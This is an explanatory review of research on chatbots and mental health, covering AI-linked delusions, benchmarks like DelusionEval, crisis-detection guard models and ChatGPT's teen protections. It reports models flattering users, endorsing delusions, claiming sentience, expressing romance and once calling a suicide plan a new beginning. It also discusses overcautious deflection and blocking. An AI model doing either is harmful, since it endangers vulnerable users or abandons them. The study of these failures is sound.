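Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period falls after that date, so 16 cases would have come after it if they were spread evenly. The eight extra cases are weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed, because chatbot use was growing quickly and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about chatbots.

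Clinicians usually think that the users were already vulnerable and the chatbot made things worse. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a model's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot can still harm people who were already vulnerable, since some people at high risk never develop a full psychosis, and a worse episode is itself an injury. But researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a sycophantic chatbot to see who falls ill, so most experiments measure the chatbot's replies rather than its effect on users.

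### How agreement builds up

The feedback loop that sycophancy creates depends on the context window, the stretch of conversation from which a model produces its next reply. If mₙ is the user's nth message and rₙ the model's reply, the model draws rₙ from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it:

P(rₙ | m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂, …, mₙ)

A model's earlier replies help shape its later ones. If a user writes that advertisements contain messages meant for them, and the model replies that the pattern is striking, its next reply continues a conversation in which it has already accepted the idea. The first version of ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, which limited this process. Some current models can take in hundreds of times as much, and some products carry memories from one conversation to the next.

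Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how conversation history affects chatbots' replies to a delusional user. One of them played a depressed, withdrawn man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The researchers then gave five other models none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same test messages. Human raters scored each reply for risky behaviour from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with the first 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation. With the full conversation, it described a thinly disguised suicide plan as "the threshold of a new beginning". The same history also made Google's Gemini 3 Pro riskier, but it made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant safer, apparently because they had more evidence that the man was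 ill. The study used only one invented user and mostly one reply per test message.

The effect of agreeing with a user also depends on what the model agrees with. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran 4,200 simulated conversations with six models, in matched versions with and without a delusion. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer suggestions to seek help in the delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44), but slightly more in the others (+0.26). Accepting the premise that someone is exhausted by work is harmless, but accepting that self-harm serves a spiritual purpose removes most of the grounds for objecting to it.

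### DelusionEval

Invented users may not talk like real ones, so *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds its test from the real transcripts of 18 users in the earlier collection. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

The test covers 16 chatbot behaviours in five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, building a relationship, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. The researchers developed these labels by reading the logs and comparing their own judgements with a model's. When three of them labelled the same messages, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.613. GPT-5.1, the automated judge in DelusionEval, matched the human majority 79.8% of the time on the 16 behaviours, with a kappa of 0.509. Because the judge differed from the human majority on about one label in five, a gap of a few points between two models means little.

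For each behaviour, the researchers picked stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had clearly shown it. This gave them 589 different stretches, from which they removed names. A tested model receives the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Before the model answers the user's following message, the researchers add the original chatbot's reply to the history instead of the tested model's, so all models face identical situations. This also means that a model can't steer the conversation somewhere safer, and gets no credit if it would have prevented the spiral.

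The table covers four of the behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one. High numbers are bad in the first three columns and good in the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
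| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 48.9 | 53.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

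Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but much of that drop comes from the researchers choosing the worst moments to test. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when it answered the same messages again. The original apps may also have added memories or instructions that the test leaves out. Comparisons between the tested models are more reliable than comparisons with the original chatbots.

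Newer, larger and reasoning models were not consistently better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash-Lite on most measures, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score for delusional content by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. In its written reasoning, one large Qwen model often classified the conversation as role-play or creative writing and continued on that basis, which suggests why longer reasoning may not help. GPT-5.4 endorsed almost no delusions, so progress has not stopped, but a clinic can't infer a model's safety from its size or release date. It also can't judge safety from delusions alone, because Qwen3.5-9B rarely encouraged them but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

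To measure the effect of conversation length, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, though some of that rise may be because shorter conversations dropped out of the comparison. After accounting for how often earlier replies had already shown each behaviour, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points and relationship-building by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. Sycophancy showed no clear change. Copying earlier bad replies therefore can't fully explain why chatbots behave worse in long conversations.

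### A 30-day script of escalating delusion

DelusionEval starts after the delusion has taken hold. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied the earlier period, when a user might still be persuaded otherwise. They wrote 30 messages from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and sleeping badly, and sent them to 15 models, one a day. He begins with a question about online privacy. By day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting people like him, and by day 18 he suspects that other people's doubts prove the manipulation is working. From day 21 he writes about the chatbot itself, which he comes to see as a self-aware ally.

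Four trained psychology students rated every reply from 1 (treats the message as a question about technology) to 4 (consistently treats it as a sign of a mental health problem). They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, was 0.761). The researchers also recorded when a model advised the man to use chatbots less or stop. They describe four courses, each with its own kind of harm.

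On day 3, after the man mentioned a bad night and thoughts of being watched, Claude Haiku 4.5 used clinical language and told him to step away from the chatbot, advice it gave on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues call this premature medicalisation, because it came before the model had explained much or helped him test his beliefs. For this man, who is becoming ill, an early warning may be worth that drawback. The drawback mainly affects worried but healthy people who ask similar questions, and the script includes no one like that.

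OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking detected the problem but only partly acted on it. They first used clinical language on days 7 and 14 and began using it consistently in the fourth week or just before. Neither advised the man to take a break from the chatbot. Both continued to act as warm, supportive companions, even though the chatbot had become part of the delusion.

Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, recognised the man's paranoia late and often wavered. This delay is harmful because his beliefs can harden in the meantime. None of the six used clinical language before day 21, when he first asks whether the chatbot is different from other algorithms. They may have been responding more to claims about AI, which developers train models to correct, than to three weeks of growing paranoia.

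Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 always treated the man's messages as questions about technology. As he got worse, they became more emotionally supportive and explained his experiences to him at greater length. They helped build the delusion by giving reasons for it or by leaving it unchallenged while his trust in them grew.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit any of these courses. They used clinical language by day 6, used it consistently from about day 10 and advised a break on most days. Opus 4.5 also remained supportive, which is probably closest to what a clinician would want, though agreement between raters on emotional support was poor. The study's main weakness is that the man's messages are fixed, so he gets worse whatever the model writes. The ratings therefore show when each model detected the problem but not whether detecting it would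 have helped him. The study also ran each model through the script only once.

### Remedies and their costs

If long conversation histories make replies worse, developers could shorten them. This would probably help with GPT-4o, whose risk score was much lower without any history. But xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 out of 3 with no history, so starting afresh would do little for its users. For the models that became safer as the conversation went on, deleting the history would also delete the warning signs. Users would lose continuity too, which is much of what makes a chatbot useful for a long project. Summaries don't look like a good substitute. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, the odds that a reply directed the user to help fell by 39%, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

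Reminders work better if they address the delusion directly. Aquilina and colleagues tested several on four open models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36 in conversations without delusions. In delusional conversations, the benefit disappeared:

0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97

The models had detected the distress in both cases but didn't act on it once the user expressed it as part of a delusion. A check for delusional beliefs, combined with a recommendation on how to reply, clearly reduced agreement with delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly reports that delusional language grew much less when the model received a running score of how delusional the user's messages were.

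The check adds a step before every reply, which increases delay and expense, and it is often wrong. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users without delusions, while OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of the delusional ones. False flags would lead a chatbot to treat ordinary unhappy people as psychotic, and missed delusions would leave the people most at risk without protection. A larger Qwen model was much more accurate, so a developer could use one model to check and another to reply.

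Training probably offers the largest gains. In delusional conversations, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53–61% for the three smaller open models. Aquilina and colleagues suspect the difference comes from training data that reward comforting a person without endorsing the belief, but the companies haven't published enough about their methods to check this. OpenAI says it has retrained ChatGPT for such conversations. Training can also make the problem worse. In experiments that Aquilina and colleagues cite, models trained to be warmer became more likely to validate false beliefs.

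A model that resists delusions can put users off by seeming cold. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 on a two-point scale for dismissing emotions and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38, although the automated judge and human raters agreed only weakly on that measure. GPT-5.5 was just as safe, so much of this coldness seems avoidable. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models in their test often took responsibility for what "they" had written earlier before disagreeing with the user. A person who has trusted a chatbot for weeks may find that easier to accept than a sudden referral to a doctor.

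## Classifiers that detect a user in crisis

Only a company that controls a model can retrain it thoroughly. A clinic or start-up that builds on another company's model often adds a guard model instead, which raises a flag when the user seems to be in danger. Depending on the product, the chatbot may then show a helpline number, or a member of staff may step in.

### How a guard model reads a conversation

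In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model they built at Sword Health, a digital health company. MindGuard classifies each user message as safe, self-harm, or harm to others, using the conversation so far as context. It doesn't classify the chatbot's replies.

The researchers worked with psychologists to define the categories by what a clinician would need to do, rather than by topic. Both "I'm drowning in work" and an account of past trauma with no sign of current danger count as safe. A past suicide attempt counts as self-harm risk only if the user connects it to present thoughts. Threats to other people have their own category because they can give a clinician a legal duty to protect the person at risk. General-purpose filters mostly look for sensitive topics, so they may fail to distinguish someone who stopped self-harming ten years ago from someone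 who plans to self-harm tonight.

A language model, not clinicians, labelled MindGuard's training data. Clinicians helped to write about 300 scenarios, which language models acted out as patient and therapist. One of those models, GLM-4.6, then labelled each of the 5,812 user messages five times, and the most common label was used. For the test set, ten psychologists played patients in 25-minute chats with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of their messages. All three agreed on 94.4% of messages, but about 96% of the messages were safe, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57.

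The classifier scores each message for how likely it is to indicate danger and flags those that score above the operator's threshold. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, the share of real crises that the system flags, but reduces specificity, the share of harmless messages that it does not flag.

Some systems add a slower second check to remove false alarms. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a later Sword Health system of this kind in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. Its classifier flags messages generously, and GPT-5-chat then rereads the flagged ones and dismisses figures of speech, past events and academic discussion. If it confirms the danger, the system gives the chatbot extra instructions to acknowledge what the user has said, clarify anything ambiguous and suggest suitable help without ending the conversation.

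Five psychologists rated the results in simulated conversations. Where there was real risk, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat as the chatbot, and from 28% to 88% with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The system flagged 92% of the risky conversations and left 85% of the safe ones unflagged. But in about a fifth of the risky conversations, its first flag came at least two turns after a psychologist had first seen danger.

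### Specialised and general-purpose detectors compared

The health technology company Verily introduced a crisis filter in October 2025. The table compares this filter and MindGuard with general-purpose alternatives. For the first three rows, the researchers set each threshold to catch 90% of the dangerous messages.

| Detector | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard (8 billion parameters) | 1,134 messages from psychologists playing patients | 90% | 96.9% |
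| Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | Same | 90% | 93.4% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion) | Same | 90% | 91.6% |
| Verily's filter | Verily's 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Verily's filter | 794 messages from a public NVIDIA set | 98.2% | 85.9% |

The test set contains about 42 dangerous messages. To catch 38 of them, MindGuard raises about 34 false alarms, compared with about 72 for Llama Guard and 92 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Having fewer false alarms would save reviewers a lot of work, but the estimates are rough. With so few dangerous messages, catching two more would raise sensitivity from 90% to 95%.

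Verily's filter looks better than MindGuard on Verily's own messages, but the two tests aren't comparable, and the filter did worse on data from elsewhere. Its false-alarm rate on the NVIDIA set was 14.1%, almost 18 times its rate on Verily's set. Clinicians labelled both sets. Verily's filter caught significantly more crises than OpenAI's moderation filter and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Both of those performed unevenly across types of crisis, sometimes catching fewer than 10% of the cases of one type. Verily's filter also raised fewer false alarms than NeMo, but not significantly fewer than OpenAI's filter.

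Both companies tested their own products. Sword Health also ran simulated attacks in which a patient starts with everyday stress and later reveals a crisis. When GLM-4.6 played the therapist, it failed to respond to the crisis in 25.1% of the conversations, and adding the smaller version of MindGuard cut this to 7.6%. But GLM-4.6 was also used to label MindGuard's training data and to judge whether each attack had succeeded, which should favour MindGuard because it was trained on GLM-4.6's labels.

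Real conversations are a harder test. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker, Slingshot AI, employs most of the researchers. Ash's guard model displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk of suicide or self-harm. To find cases it missed, the researchers used a language model to pick out 800 conversations with possible risk. The guard model had flagged 456 of these, and clinicians who read the rest found real risk in 80. The guard model therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases in this group, and a smaller share if any of its 456 flags were wrong.

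In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot itself had already given the user crisis resources. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The guard model missed later messages written only in the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly. Two imperfect safeguards can therefore work well together if they fail on different messages. Clinicians did not read the conversations that the language model had not flagged, so there may have been more misses.

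### Why most alarms are false when crises are rare

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,500 of a million users are in crisis, the same share that OpenAI estimated for possible suicidal planning. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. The share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is:

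1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Higher sensitivity barely changes this. If a detector caught 99% of the crises, 13% of its alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, specificity would have to reach about 99.86%. If the detector were as accurate as Verily's filter was on the company's own messages, 16% of the alarms would be right. If it were only as accurate as the filter was on the NVIDIA set, it would raise about 141,000 false alarms, and only 1% of all alarms would be right.

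The same detector is much more useful where crises are common. If one in 20 users of a specialised service were in crisis, 83% of its alarms would be right. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, moderators found suicide risk in about 8.5% of peer-support chats. The study's AI detector had a specificity of only 90.5%, yet 46% of its flags matched the moderators' judgement. The other 14,735 flags did not. The moderators worked with the detector's help, so their judgement was not a fully independent check on it.

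High precision is also possible when crises are rare. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested a detector at Cerebral, an American telehealth company whose patients can message their care teams. Only 0.55% of the 102,471 messages in the test month were crises, but 66% of the alerts were for real crises, because the detector's keyword filter and simple statistical model together avoided flagging about 99.7% of the harmless messages. Many of those were probably easy to rule out, since patients also used the chat to reschedule appointments.

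The illustration counts one decision per user, but a guard model makes a new decision after every message. At MindGuard's false-alarm rate of 3.1% per message, a harmless conversation with 17 user messages would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower because errors cluster.

### How the response sets the threshold

Whether a precision of 12% is acceptable depends on what an alarm sets off. Let B be the good that a response does for someone in crisis and C the harm it does to someone who isn't. If p is the probability that this user is in crisis, the response is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

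p > C / (B + C)

At Cerebral, every alert went to a human reviewer. Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis, and they chose 20. That ratio implies a threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. The team used 1% instead, probably because the model's scores were not accurate probabilities. Patients had waited more than nine hours on average for a response before the system was introduced, but with it a crisis specialist typically assessed a flagged message within 8 to 13 minutes.

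That arrangement would be hard to copy at ChatGPT's size. Across 700 million weekly users, the illustrative detector would raise about eight million alarms a week. If each took five minutes to read, reading them all would require about 16,500 full-time staff.

A helpline message is easy to send and does little harm to a user who doesn't need it, so the threshold for sending one can be very low. Google chose this kind of response for its chatbot Gemini. In *An update on our mental health work*, Bell and Richardson (2026) announced a more direct path to crisis support in the app, along with $30 million for helplines. But the message may also do little good, and a user who sees the same helpline number every evening will probably stop noticing it.

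Alerting a parent can do more good and more harm. ChatGPT already sends some alerts to parents, and a parent can remove pills or sit with a child through the night. But an alert reveals private thoughts, and sometimes the parent is the reason for the distress. If an alert helped a teenager in crisis three times as much as it harmed one who was safe, it would be justified only when the chance of a crisis was above 25%. After an average alarm from the illustrative detector, that chance is 12%, which is too low to justify an alert.

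The police can reach someone who is about to die, but a visit can also go badly wrong. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that people who have been suicidal raise concerns about such "active rescue", especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear that a call will end in an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. If a mistaken visit did as much harm as a justified one did good, sending the police would make sense only when the visit was more than 50% likely to be justified. A sensible product would therefore use a sensitive detector to decide which users to ask about their safety or refer to a human reviewer, and would contact a third party only after a reviewer had found much stronger evidence.

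### What happens to people whom a chatbot deflects

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three general-purpose safety filters on 258 real counselling transcripts and found that the filters mostly flagged too little, whereas a common worry is that they stop people from talking about trauma, abuse or self-harm at all. OpenAI's filter flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about 90% of those flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Counsellors routinely give guidance, so blocking everything Llama Guard flagged would interrupt a good deal of normal counselling.

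The filters also missed most harmful replies. Of the therapist replies the researchers labelled toxic or inappropriate, OpenAI's filter caught 9%, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard's overall score implies that it also flagged about 33% of the acceptable replies, so it was hardly better than chance.

Kim and colleagues tested filters on finished transcripts, so they did not observe anyone being turned away. If general-purpose filters flag so little, deflection probably comes more from how developers train chatbots and what their products do after a flag. The evidence about its effects comes mainly from personal accounts. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots during a mental health crisis, one person complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This person went to sleep without calling. Overall, 16%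 of respondents went to sleep after their conversations, which the researchers consider less desirable than seeking help but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Many respondents were wary of human services, so a referral sent them back to help they had been avoiding.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that one user felt the American crisis line 988 had invaded their privacy by checking their location. Clinicians in the same study generally supported referrals but recognised that being redirected can feel like abandonment. They suggested that a chatbot acknowledge the person's feelings before referring them. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt scripted refusal can leave a distressed person more isolated and so raise the risk of physical harm. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. None of these studies shows how often deflection leads to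 self-harm, and people who close the app and never return are the hardest to study.

Google's clinical director, Megan Jones Bell, has said that simply shutting conversations down "could do more harm than good", according to HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026). If a chatbot continues the conversation, it also needs a plan for users who decline crisis care. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a test of 17 chatbots, points out that a first refusal is to be expected, yet neither laws nor the usual safety tests specify what a chatbot should do after that.

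People who favour cautious thresholds reply that missing a crisis is worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed crisis may end in death, whereas a user irritated by a false alarm can come back later. Areias and colleagues followed this reasoning when they counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist saw danger. The clinicians in *Beyond the Single Turn* add that a language model's replies are too unpredictable to rely on in a crisis, so referring the user elsewhere, even clumsily, may be safer than continuing a fluent conversation.

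Clinicians may favor caution even when they know its drawbacks. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a guardrail that checks a chatbot's replies against clinicians' rules. When it can't determine a fact, such as whether the user is in crisis, it defaults to the more dangerous possibility. The researchers tested it on 500 prompts that sound risky but that most guard models classify as harmless. After they revised the rules and instructions, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. They showed this increase to the two clinicians on the team and offered them less cautious options, but both kept the cautious default.

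The clinicians' choice is weaker evidence for caution than it seems. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether the default catches crises that a less cautious setting would miss. Only 6 of the 50 extra blocks came from the clinicians' rule changes. The other 44 came from new wording in the instructions for extracting facts. That wording led the model to give more answers that the system could not use, and the default treated those as signs of danger. Better engineering could probably remove many of these blocks without loosening the rules.

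The argument for caution justifies a low threshold for asking a user directly about suicide, since a person who is safe can say so. It is a much weaker reason for ending the conversation, which leaves someone in real danger alone. The system that Areias and colleagues tested continues the conversation after a flag, but the psychologists rated its responses only in conversations with real risk. The effect of those responses in the 15% of safe conversations that the system flagged by mistake has not yet been measured.

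## ChatGPT's protections for distressed and teenage users

ChatGPT combines almost every kind of guardrail, including training, classifiers, helpline referrals, alerts to parents and age-based limits. OpenAI added or strengthened many of them from September 2025 onwards, while families were suing it over the deaths of their children.

### The lawsuits

Families have filed several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT guided teenagers towards suicide or responded badly when they wrote about suicidal feelings. The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. OpenAI has denied the allegations in that case.

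In 2026, families of the victims of a school shooting in British Columbia also sued OpenAI, alleging, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), that ChatGPT was complicit in their children's injuries or deaths. These families seek to hold OpenAI responsible for harm to people other than the user. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI still faced a string of lawsuits over young people in August 2026 and disputed the families' claims that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to the harm.

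Chat logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but a court can't tell from them what a teenager would have done without it. Doctors have the same difficulty when a user develops delusions. A company can improve its chatbot's replies without settling that question, and OpenAI's first large change was to how the model itself responds.

### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the models' replies, or advising on the general approach. The company wrote detailed guides to how the model should and should not respond to severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It considers reliance a concern when a user's attachment to the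 chatbot comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

OpenAI gives an example in which a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges the fear but tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or the 988 crisis line. It warmly tells a user who prefers talking to AI over people that it can add to human company but shouldn't replace it. OpenAI also gave users access to more crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks, and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

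OpenAI's headline result was a 65–80% drop in unsatisfactory replies, meaning those that did not fully comply with its guides. That range comes from real conversations, and two other methods the company used gave different results.

| Area | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Replies that passed automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
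| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The first column compares the October model with the version of GPT-5 from August 15. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The estimate also leaves out any relevant conversations that OpenAI's detectors missed.

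For the second column, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their figures are not a direct check on the first column. Their disagreements may also have hidden some of the improvement, because two models' scores move closer together if raters sometimes mark good replies as bad and bad ones as good.

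The automated tests show the largest gains, but these gains call for the most caution. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report on the same update, gives nearly identical scores for psychosis and reliance based on a narrower definition. Under that definition, a language model checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies forbid, so a reply could pass without giving a distressed person much help.

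Since all three methods found an improvement in all three areas, the update probably made ChatGPT safer, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The addendum also shows that this set of tests did not cover psychosis or emotional reliance when OpenAI launched the August model. OpenAI tested that model in both areas only later, then added them to the standard tests for future releases.

### How ChatGPT for Teens works

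In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It first showed them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that this is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses media and technology for families.

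The first layer is age prediction. ChatGPT applies the teenage settings to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, and to anyone its system estimates to be under 18, even if the account has an adult's birthdate. The system, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, uses a machine learning model to estimate age from how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, the topics they discuss and the age they state. Adults mistaken for teenagers get a more restricted chatbot, and teenagers mistaken for adults get none of the protections that depend on age.

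In the teenage version of ChatGPT, the model is supposed to follow stricter rules. It should not express personal feelings for the user, claim to be conscious or suggest that it has a body. The rules also exclude romantic language and first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. OpenAI trains the model on extra safety data so that it doesn't present itself as a substitute for real relationships and directs teenagers who may need support to parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and the teenager can't turn it off.

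A parent who links their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and may receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it would send these alerts only in "limited high-risk situations" and restrict what they reveal. It was also adding alerts about eating disorders. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take a break after they have used it for 90 minutes within three hours.

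For schoolwork, Study Mode gives hints, explains steps and asks questions to check understanding. If a request looks like an attempt to avoid doing an assignment, ChatGPT can suggest switching to this mode. Teenagers or parents can also schedule Study Hours, during which eligible new chats start in Study Mode. Even if tutors that give hints improve learning, students may not keep them switched on.

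OpenAI tightened the rules again at the end of October. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that ChatGPT would give under-18s less practical information about weapons, and that some limits would apply to all ages. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reported that the stricter firearms rules for teenagers cover even questions that appear harmless. This will probably frustrate some teenagers who hunt or are writing about a war. But a model that sees only one question can't easily tell them from someone planning an attack, and a limit for all ages works even when age prediction fails.

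### Common Sense Media's before-and-after test

The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts had the new version and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. The two rounds covered more than 4,000 prompts. In October, the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer a safe version.

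Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some results were worse than before the launch. Across the mental health conditions the institute tested, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the institute considered necessary. The institute also sets a 95% pass mark for five especially severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, despite the rules against this.

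Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account, and no parent account received an alert. If each new account had a 25% chance of triggering an alert, the chance that 13 accounts would trigger none would be about 2%. Accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics did trigger alerts. The institute infers that the system relies more on a teenager's accumulated history than on the severity of a single message.

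Considering account history is defensible because it can reduce false alarms. OpenAI had also promised alerts only in limited situations, so some missing alerts are intentional. But parents would reasonably expect an alert after an explicit statement about suicide, and a teenager in crisis may have opened an account that day and have little history to consider. Parents who trust the alerts may also watch their child less closely, so unreliable alerts can leave a family worse off than having none.

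Age prediction also failed. Accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched to the teenage version, even after repeated use over many days. In some conversations, the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it, but the account still did not change. People sometimes lie or joke about their age, and an adult tester's habits may lead the classifier to label the account as adult. Even so, applying the stricter settings when someone says they are 13, at least until the system has better evidence, would inconvenience an adult only slightly and could matter a great deal to a child.

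The learning features were also easy to avoid. One option lets students see the answer and skip the tutoring, and they can leave Study Mode during hours a parent has set. These gaps are less dangerous than a missed crisis, but they matter because the feature is meant for the students most tempted to skip the work. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one on alerts, friendliness or homework.

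The institute receives money from philanthropists and the technology industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. Such funding could make a tester lenient towards a sponsor or hard on a sponsor's rival. The harsh verdict makes leniency towards OpenAI unlikely, but it doesn't rule out bias against the company. Others can easily check some findings, such as the missing alerts, but the number of missed referrals depends on the institute's view of when a referral is necessary.

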